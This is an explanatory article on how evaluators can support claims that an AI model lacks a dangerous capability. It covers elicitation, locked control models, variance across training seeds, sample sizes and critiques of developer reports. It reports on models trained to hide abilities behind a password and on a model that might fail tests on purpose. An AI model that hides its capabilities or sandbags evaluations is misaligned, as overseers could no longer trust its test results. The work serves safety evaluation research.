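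If the training answers are random, EDL is zero on average, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. But learning a format can still look like revealing an ability. A model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned to write "The answer is" before its answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, which must stay the same when comparing models. The paper is theoretical, and evaluators would still have to decide how many bits count as teaching an ability rather than revealing it.

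Another way to check whether a model already has a capability is to limit how much of the model training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap under study. A change that small has little room to store a new skill, so the model probably had much of the ability already. But half was the most that this training recovered, so a model's failure to improve when so few parameters are trained would not show that it lacks the ability.

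Evaluators can also test the model on tasks held out from the training. If training on web servers also enables the model to break into mail servers with a different kind of flaw, the training examples probably did not supply the whole method. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and that unlocking carried over between mathematics and code. This transfer often occurred even when each area had its own secret phrase. But training can also teach general lessons that help with held-out tasks, so the evaluator should give the same training to a model believed to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the ability.

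Whether the distinction matters depends on who the claim covers. Donoway and colleagues note that a hidden ability may be available to people with little data or computing power, while a missing one takes more resources to add. For a group that can fine-tune the model on 2,000 examples, it makes no difference whether the ability was hidden or missing. The password claim excludes fine-tuning, so a success after heavy training wouldn't refute it. If the model succeeds after training on only three examples, the evaluator should search again for a prompt that produces the same result.

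If fine-tuning fails to produce the capability, the evaluator doesn't have to work out whether training revealed an existing capability or taught a new one. The failure is useful evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided the demonstrations were good and the same training succeeded on a locked control, a model that has the capability but was trained to hide it.

### Running an elicitation experiment

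The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for eliciting a model's capabilities. Researchers first establish a baseline, choose how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both the methods that worked and those that didn't. When an evaluator claims that a model lacks a capability, the list of failed methods is part of the evidence because it shows how thoroughly they searched for it.

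The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

The International Network advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring the model's behaviour, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning their methods, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final test only.

These proportions are poorly suited to showing that a model lacks a capability, which takes failures on many different tasks. With 100 servers, the final test might include only 25, and a model that failed on all of them might still be able to break into up to 11% of similar servers. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. If 20 servers are enough for tuning, the other 80 can go into the final test, and failures on all 80 would lower the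 bound to 3.7%. If the final setup also fails on the tuning servers, the evaluator can reasonably count those failures too, because tuning on those servers should have made success there more likely.

### When to stop

METR's guidelines include a stopping rule based on why the model fails. A spurious failure, such as one caused by a program that cuts off the instructions, has a simple fix that works for almost any task. A real failure, such as repeated mistakes in technical reasoning, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has a fix that helps with one task but could hurt on another. For example, telling the model to check every step may prevent errors on a short task but use up the token budget on a long one.

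The evaluator keeps improving the setup on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain. Before stopping, they must also have addressed every major type of failure, or have addressed the top five causes and found that new ones keep appearing. On the final tasks, they either fix the cause of any remaining spurious failures and rerun those attempts, or count them as successes. Fixing and rerunning is better for the password claim, because its threshold is 0.10% and counting even one refusal in 300 attempts as a success would put the observed rate above that.

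METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the types of failure behave as expected. The rule is still more useful than stopping when the evaluator runs out of ideas, because someone else can check the logs to see whether the evaluator followed it.

Many evaluators stop when further work no longer improves the score. At that point one method has reached its limit, but another may do better. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, adding more demonstrations from Llama-7B stopped helping while the models were still well below their ceiling, and better demonstrations then took them much closer to it. An evaluator who had only the weak demonstrations could easily have mistaken the plateau for the models' ceiling.

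When every attempt fails, the success rate can't show whether further prompt work has stopped helping. The password model's success rate would be zero after an hour of prompt work and after two days, even if the team was making progress. The evaluator needs a measure that can change, such as how often the model finds the vulnerable service, or its success rate on easier servers.

The locked controls can also help the team decide how long to search. If the team took between 3 and 11 hours to unlock each of five controls, a two-day search is reasonable. If even the quickest took nearly two days, the search was probably too short. Abilities that are naturally hidden may take longer to find, so the slowest control is a better guide than the average.

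METR suggests asking a second team to try to beat the result. If each team has an 80% chance of finding the ability when it exists, and no chance of a false success, one team's failure favors absence by 5 to 1, and independent failures by both teams favor it by 25 to 1. To keep its search independent, the second team should start with only the task, the model and the budget, and see the first team's prompts and scaffold only after trying its own ideas.

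## How many model instances are enough

Two teams learn only about the model they were given, however well they search. The 300 password failures came from one dated version of one model, and an evaluator might want to use them to support any of three claims.

| Claim | What it covers | What the evaluator has to sample |
|---|---|---|
| This model cannot recover the password | One released model | Attempts, prompts and tasks |
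| Models trained this way cannot | Every model the same training recipe could produce | Separately trained copies |
| Language models cannot | A whole class, perhaps including future members | Different models |

A training recipe is the combination of architecture, data and settings used to train a model. A claim about a recipe matters to a developer who plans to retrain the model, or to a regulator who wants to approve a training method. One released model that lacks the capability is a single observation for such a claim. By the zero-success formula, up to 95% of the other models from the same recipe could still have the capability, and more attempts on the same model would not change that number.

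*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) distinguishes fixed factors, which the experimenter holds constant, from random factors, which the experimenter samples from a stated distribution. Results generalize only over the random factors. In most evaluations, the model is a fixed factor and the tasks are at best a random one.

If an evaluator can pay for 3,000 attempts and has several models to choose from, how they divide the attempts matters a great deal. In this table, a capable model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and all of the evaluator's attempts have failed.

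| Models | Attempts per model | Largest share of models that could be capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 600 | 45% |
| 10 | 300 | 27% |
| 20 | 150 | 18% |
| 60 | 50 | 12% |

With 50 attempts, the evaluator would miss a capable model about 60% of the time, but testing 60 models more than compensates for this. The table assumes that the models are a random sample, which is realistic for copies trained from one recipe but rarely for a class of models.

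### The same recipe, a different model

Training begins with random parameters and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a developer who changes only the seed gets a different model.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but between 0% and 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, on a related set of sentences, some copies used syntax with relative success, while the others failed badly because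 they more or less ignored word order. An evaluator who tested only one of the worst copies could have concluded that BERT never learns to distinguish subject from object when fine-tuned this way.

Those copies all started from one pretrained BERT and differed only in the fine-tuning. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 BERT models, each pretrained separately from scratch, so that other researchers could study the differences between them.

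Some of the measured differences between copies come from luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its variation was real. Evaluators therefore need to test each copy on enough questions to distinguish real differences from luck.

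The best evidence on newer types of model comes from Pythia, a family of small open models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 including the five originals. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks hardly depended on the random seed. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs in which the training loss had spiked.

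The copies agreed much less on individual questions. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two copies would pick the same answer by chance on a quarter of questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they picked the same answer on about 62%. Stable averages are therefore weak evidence of whether every copy can do one particular thing.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a clear case of this in the same Pythia models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, the next number should be 9. At the smaller sizes, only some copies learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten copies learned it, though at different points in training. Each copy passed or failed on a single prompt, which is a weak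 test, but Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings also hold with several prompts.

### Abilities that depend on the seed

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. For some abilities, most training runs produce a model that either has the ability or lacks it, with few in between. Larger models or more relevant data increase the share of runs that produce the ability. This share can rise gradually, but a researcher who trains only one model per size sees a sudden jump at the first size where the run succeeds.

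To use less compute than full retraining, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. For a model three times as large, this happened at 10%.

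The copies that scored near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so this experiment does not show that they lacked the knowledge MMLU tests. In an experiment without this problem, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. On test sentences where the two rules gave different questions, most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Repeatedly testing one of the models that scored 0% would not have revealed that others could score 100%.

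The training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, even though the models' abilities did not. A developer therefore cannot assume that two copies with the same loss have the same abilities.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how five Pythia copies of each size predicted the next token. Late in training, the larger copies became more alike, but the smallest never did. The copies' predictions for rare tokens differed more at the end of training than at the start. Skills that depend on rarely mentioned facts, such as the details of an obscure software flaw, may likewise vary more between copies than common skills do, though the study measured only next-token predictions.

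If an ability appears in 30% of training runs, a developer who trains one model will find it absent 70% of the time. The developer would then be right that the released model lacks the ability, but wrong to claim that the training recipe can't produce it. This error is most likely for abilities that models of that size are only beginning to acquire, which evaluators are often asked about.

### What retraining costs

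Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report that training one model at each of eight sizes took 136,070 hours of processor time. If an hour costs $3, repeating this with a new seed would cost about $400,000, and 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. At that price, failures in every copy would give these bounds:

| Copies that all lack the capability | Largest share of future copies that could have it | Approximate cost |
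|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $1.2 million |
| 10 | 26% | $4 million |
| 25 | 11% | $10 million |
| 59 | 5% | $24 million |

Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and took 72,300 processor-hours to train on 300 billion tokens. Developers now often train on tens of trillions of tokens, and they do not retrain frontier models dozens of times to see whether an ability varies between runs. The largest repeatedly trained model that van der Wal and colleagues list is Llama-2-7B, whose ten instances have not been released.

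Researchers repeat training runs less often as models get larger, even when they are studying training methods. An earlier study, based on one run, reported that a short warm-up on artificial languages saves a third of the training data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment with three seeds per setup. In 22 of the 48 setups with the smallest models, the warm-up helped in some runs and hurt in others. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the same technique on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but ran almost every setup only once.

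Frontier models may vary less than the small models in these results, since larger models acquired the tested abilities more reliably in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. But larger models also attempt harder tasks, and at any size there may be some tasks that only a fraction of training runs would learn. Identifying those tasks for a given frontier model requires retraining it, so an evaluator who has only the released model should limit claims to that model.

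### From a few models to a class

Suppose the evaluator tries the password task on five different models and they all fail. Even if the five were a random sample of language models, and the test never missed a capable one, up to 45% of language models could still be able to do the task.

Claims about a small, closed class are easier to support. Suppose the claim covers only 12 named models and the evaluator tests five picked at random. If all five fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most four of the 12 are capable. Testing the other seven would remove the sampling error. This works for "the models our company offers its staff" but not for "language models", because nobody can list them all.

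Evaluators often choose models that are cheap, popular or already installed. Models also resemble one another because developers use much of the same public text, similar architectures and similar training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. If five models all lack a skill because the same material was missing from their training data, they amount to little more than one observation. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the design effect reduces five models to an effective sample of 1.7. This raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of models that have the skill from 45% to 83%. Testing five fine-tuned copies of the same base model might bring the bound close to 95%.

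*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes a failure shared by every architecture tested. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, read the birth years of three people and then three statements such as "B was born in the same year as A". When asked for the second group's birth years, the models could only guess. This may not mean that the architectures cannot combine two facts. Allen-Zhu attributes failures in complex reasoning mostly to gaps in the training data, and points out that such skills may appear only in larger models trained on more text. Testing more architectures at the same scale would probably have produced the same failure.

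At that scale, the seed and data order can also change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, so they alone may explain a small difference between two architectures.

Matteucci and Neumann's method uses a small pilot to estimate how large a study must be for a repetition to give similar results. It is useful when models differ in the pilot. When they all fail, the method, like the usual standard error, gives an uncertainty of zero and wrongly implies that no more models are needed. For a claim about a class of models, the evaluator should instead use the zero-success bound and explain why the tested models represent the rest of the class.

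### Testing the strongest model

Since random sampling of models is impractical, evaluators often test only the strongest one. They argue that if it cannot recover the password, weaker models can't either. This is a much better argument than one based on a few conveniently chosen models, and it takes only one evaluation. The argument assumes that the strongest model can do the task whenever a weaker one can.

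Some evidence supports this assumption. In the repetition task, the larger Pythia models succeeded with every seed, while some of the smaller ones failed. But the assumption concerns one task, and "strongest" usually means best on average across many. The BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues tested were within 1.2 points of each other on the usual benchmark but up to 66 points apart on swapped sentences, so the benchmark score would have been a poor way to find the copy that did best on swapped sentences.

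Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a model has a capability either. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which larger models had lower average accuracy. The successful runs kept improving with size, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. In such a range, a developer's larger model could easily lack an ability that the smaller one has.

The argument can also fail for more practical reasons:

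- The strongest model may refuse a request that a weaker one accepts.
- Someone may have fine-tuned a weaker model for exactly this kind of task.
- A weaker model may be cheap enough to make up for its lower success rate. If the strongest model recovers a password in 5% of attempts at $40 each, a password costs $800 on average. A weaker model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts at $2 each recovers one for $400.

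An evaluator can use easier tasks to check the assumption that weaker models fail where the strongest model fails. Suppose the strongest model breaks into 70 of 100 easier servers, and a weaker model breaks into 6 of the remaining 30, or 20%. If four such models each had a similar, independent chance of breaking into the hard server, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. The evaluator could then infer little about the class from the strongest model's failure. Each model needs several attempts per server, because with one attempt each, the weaker model may beat the strongest on some servers by luck.

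If weaker models sometimes outperform stronger ones, the evaluator should test the top model in every ranking relevant to the claim. For the password task, these might be the best general model, the best model on security tasks, the best open model fine-tuned for security work, and the best model available for $2 an attempt. If all four fail, the evaluator still can't put a bound on the class, but has ruled out the most likely exceptions.

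### Checkpoints, updates and fine-tuned copies

One model name can cover many different models. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The Pythia checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the training run. Showing that one checkpoint lacks a capability is therefore weak evidence that the next one lacks it, as AISI found when a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower exercise.

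A model that fails every time may differ very little from one that succeeds. Baherwani and colleagues showed this with attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. This doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint had the capability in any practical sense, because nobody could have copied the patterns before the later checkpoint existed.

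Accuracy can also fall during training, as it did in all but the largest PolyPythias models, and most of all in the smallest. The latest checkpoint a developer has released is therefore not necessarily the most capable at a given task. A claim about all the released checkpoints needs a test of each, or at least of several from different stages of training.

The provider of a model used over the internet can replace it without changing its name or announcing the switch. Lin lists model versions among the technical details that can produce misleading results, and GPT-3's changed answers in 2022 may be an example. If this happens halfway through the password evaluation, the 300 failures are split into 150 for each model, and the upper bound for each rises from 1% to 2%.

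Recording the version number and date helps only if the provider changes the number whenever it changes the model. The evaluator can also rerun a few fixed tasks at the start and end. Tasks that the model solves about half the time are the most useful because their success rate can rise or fall. With 50 attempts each time, a rise from 50% to 80% is unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 50% to 60% could easily be. Unchanged results rule out a large change on those tasks but not a small one.

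Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a claim about the released version does not cover fine-tuned copies of it. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Snell and others in which fine-tuning on a task brought out an ability in models smaller than those that show it without fine-tuning. A test has to include fine-tuning to support a claim about fine-tuned copies.

One fine-tuning run is not enough for this, because the differences among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies came only from the randomness of fine-tuning. If 15% of runs would produce the ability, a single run has an 85% chance of not producing it, but ten runs have an 80% chance of producing it at least once. Fine-tuning is usually far cheaper than pretraining, so even 59 runs may be affordable. If none of the 59 produced the ability, at most 5% of further runs with the same data and method could be expected to produce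 it. Testing other data or another method would require new runs.

### When a class claim expires

A claim that covers future models can become false even if the original test had no mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

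These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, and the update that produced it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but they can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% on all 50 would have meant about 9% on the rest.

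In July 2025, an evaluator could reasonably have said that language models solve hardly any Tier 4 problems. Fourteen months later this was wrong. Testing every model available in July 2025 would not have prevented the error, because GPT-6 Astra did not exist yet. The claim that no model tested at the launch scored above about 5% on the original problems is still true, but it is now less useful for predicting what current models can do.

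An absence claim about a class should therefore name the latest release date it covers, and the evaluator should say when to repeat the test. The evaluator could base the retest date on how fast scores on related tasks have risen. Between the two Tier 4 results, the odds of solving a problem grew by a factor of about 1.6 per month. If the odds of recovering the password grew that fast, the best available model would go from 0.01% to the 0.10% threshold in about five months. This estimate is very rough because it relies on two scores from different problem sets, and on mathematics rather than security. But it suggests that such a claim may hold for months rather than years, and that the test should be repeated sooner if a new model beats the strongest one tested.

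## Judging a published claim of absence

Most people who rely on an absence claim never see the attempts behind it, only the scores and conclusion in the model card or system card. They can still work out whether the test was large enough to support the conclusion, and whether the developer has explained how the conclusion follows from the scores.

### Tests too small for their conclusions

Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect that one model gives harmful answers half as often as another. This table shows four of them, with the exact upper bound that each suite would give if a model produced no harmful answers at all:

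| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, but none of the eight suites reaches it at these rates. A developer who compared two models on AdvBench would miss a halving of the harm rate more than 75% of the time. If the rate fell from 8% to 4%, half the suites would be large enough to reach 80% power.

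The suites are more useful for setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts.

Kaur assumed these harm rates and used only the number of prompts from each suite, so the figures are not a ranking of the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Its 2,100 questions are a Chinese subset that excludes items with highly sensitive keywords, so SafetyBench, the largest suite, may reveal little about the most dangerous requests.

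Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from ordinary users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This gives reason to doubt that the results describe ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those of attackers.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their statistical tests to published data on dangerous capabilities. They found that several widely cited negative findings lack statistical power at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. The 300 password attempts are an extreme case, since no result from them could have supported the 0.10% threshold.

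If a developer reports 100 failures and concludes that a model would not help an attacker, the upper bound on the model's success rate is still 2.95%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The developer's conclusion may be correct, but 100 failures are not enough to establish it.

This check requires the number of attempts, which developers often leave out. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and total attempts. None of the nine described how strongly attempts on the same prompt resembled each other. A score of "0%" could mean no successes in 30 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 9.5%, or none in 3,000, which gives 0.1%. If the score was rounded, it could also mean one success in 300.

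Eight of those nine documents date from 2023 or 2024, and the ninth is from May 2025, so the review is a poor guide to what developers report now.

### Scores without an argument

Even a large enough test doesn't support a claim of absence if nobody explains what its score means. Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for failing to explain this in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

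OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. On three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth, OpenAI observed that scores were approaching the test's ceiling. OpenAI did not explain why these results counted against a dangerous capability or what results would have indicated one. It also reported that its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises and concluded that this was not enough to be dangerous, but did not say what score would be.

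Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological capabilities. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. For an earlier model, Anthropic had described one biology test as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In its Claude 4 report, it said that results on the same test were below the threshold and didn't mention its earlier doubts.

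Stein-Perlman also doubted the elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable, but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind raised its score on one AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, and says outsiders can't assess elicitation systematically from what companies publish.

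McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. To meet one of these criteria, developers must state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. The criteria cover only reporting, so a developer can meet all of them with a bad test, as long as readers can tell from the report that the test is bad.

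Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the standard. But no report gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

Case studies by Reed and colleagues show how much an omission can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of its earlier models, but not with people's. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer.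 When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of problem, but the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

Reporting has changed since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, though they examined only three. Some outside testers now publish exact counts, as Irregular did for GPT-6 Astra.

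Companies have also stopped making some of the claims that critics attacked. The title of an August 2025 post on the forum where Stein-Perlman's critique appeared, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, means that companies had begun to base their case for safety on preventing users from reaching a capability rather than on the model lacking it. Failures caused by refusals don't show that a model lacks a capability, but they are the relevant evidence when testing whether users can get around its safeguards.

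### A trial that found no difference

Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, but Hong and colleagues (2026) measured whether models help people. In their randomized trial, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

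These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. Nine successes are too few to show that language models do not help novices. A standard approximate interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made completion anywhere from one-fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely.

If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of 153 people would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 640 people. The smallest increase the trial could reliably detect was to about 22%, more than three times the original rate.

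Hong and colleagues also combined the results on the individual tasks, which had many more successes. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate points in the opposite direction from the completion rates. Because the interval includes 1, it doesn't establish a benefit, but a sizeable one remains possible.

The trial does support a narrower absence claim. Four of 77 people completed the sequence, which gives an exact upper bound of 11.5% on the completion rate, so it is unlikely that more than about one in nine comparable novices could complete it with those models in the same conditions. This would be reassuring if the danger required most novices to succeed, but much less so if one success among hundreds of people would be enough. The result does not cover the models of 2026 or people with laboratory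 training.

### A threshold not reached

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic concludes that the model did not reach its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This claim does not include a success rate. Evaluators cannot have a model attempt the actual task thousands of times and count the failures, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of related skills and expert judgements of how far the model falls short.

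When a paper tests a model on tasks related to a dangerous one, its claim that the model can't do the dangerous task depends on two inferences. The first is that the results reflect the model's skill at the related tasks, which raises the usual questions about prompts, scoring and elicitation. The second is that a model with that level of skill can't do the dangerous task. No number of attempts can establish this second inference, which requires an argument that a model able to do the dangerous task would have done better on the related ones.

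This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. A low score on an easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a harder skill, but when a model answers nearly every question correctly, the claim rests on expert judgement alone. Experts may well be right that a model with excellent scores lacks the originality or reliability to design something new. But their judgement doesn't come with a 95% bound, so readers need to know who the experts were, what they saw, whether any disagreed, and what would have persuaded them that the model had reached the threshold.

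Comparing a model with an earlier one is useful only if the earlier model's own result was well supported. If a developer clears each model because it is only slightly better than the last, ten small improvements can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

Some critics think better reporting cannot fix these problems. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. There is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance, and further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model could always succeed where earlier attempts failed.

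GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw in the original tests of a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. Stein-Perlman mentions a jump from 5% to 100%, evidently in the same tests, and adds that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. The original evaluators' conclusion was therefore correct, but their tests were not good evidence for it.

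Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from their prompts. A model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, but a user might get it to succeed by including the right examples in the prompt.

These are good arguments against the claim that a model cannot do something under any conditions, which sampling could not have supported anyway. They don't refute a claim limited to a specific model version, budget, amount of elicitation and date. If the evaluators had reported that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws with their scaffold, Naptime's result would not have contradicted that claim. But it would be a mistake to apply the claim to people who might build a better scaffold.

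Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They think evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of a current model, because evaluators need only consider what people could get the model to do. The evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which is easier if the evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training and the attackers cannot. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met these conditions, especially against well-resourced governments.

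The main disagreement about misuse is whether the conditions in a claim, such as the password evaluation's two days of work on prompts, match what people who might misuse the model could do.

The reply is weaker for a model that pursues its own aims. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, so evaluators can no longer use the effort of human attackers to judge how hard they need to try. The model might also fail tests on purpose. A bounded, dated claim is still true of the conditions it covers, but the model might do harm under different ones.

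### Evidence other than repeated failure

An evaluator can sometimes support an absence claim without many attempts. For example, anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude, without running it, that it cannot process audio input. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives this as a trivial example of an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system could not do certain tasks even if nobody tried to prevent it.

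A missing input or tool is strong evidence that a capability is absent because it applies to every prompt, but only for the system as it stands. If someone connects GPT-2 to a program that transcribes speech, the combined system can respond to a recording. A model with no network connection cannot break into a remote server until a user gives it a command line. The evaluator therefore has to show that the people covered by the claim cannot supply the missing part.

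Failure at an easier step that the dangerous task requires is also evidence that a model lacks the capability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill at solving such problems in practice, since the real work is harder than choosing an answer from a list. A score above 60% would be only slight evidence that the model has the skill. Anthropic similarly called a group of hacking exercises effective for ruling out risk, because a model that couldn't solve them would be unlikely to help with real attacks.

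For the password task, the easier step might be listing the services running on the server. Suppose any model that can recover the password would list them correctly at least half the time. Five failures in a row at this step would then be enough to support the claim of absence, because such a model would fail all five at most about 3% of the time.

Without that assumption, testing the easier step doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, because limiting its success rate to 0.10% would take the same 2,920 failures as before. The assumption is also doubtful at such a low threshold, since a model might recover the password only once in a thousand attempts because it rarely gets past the first step. The evaluator can check the assumption with positive controls that have low success rates, and also has to make sure that the model can't recover the password without the step. Barnett and Thiergart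 raise the related problem, for predictions about future models, that an easier skill need not appear before a dangerous one.

The third kind of evidence is a safety margin, a gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) concedes that better scaffolding might later make even GPT-2 more dangerous, though GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It concludes that developers need a large margin to make a cautious inability argument.

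The Naptime result gives a rough idea of how large. Going from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds of success by about 47. If a new scaffold did the same for the password model, a success rate of 0.10% would become 4.4%. To keep the rate below 0.10% after such an improvement, the model would have to start below about 0.0022%. Showing this by direct attempts would take about 139,000 failures and cost $278,000. (A gain on one task may of course be larger or smaller on another.)

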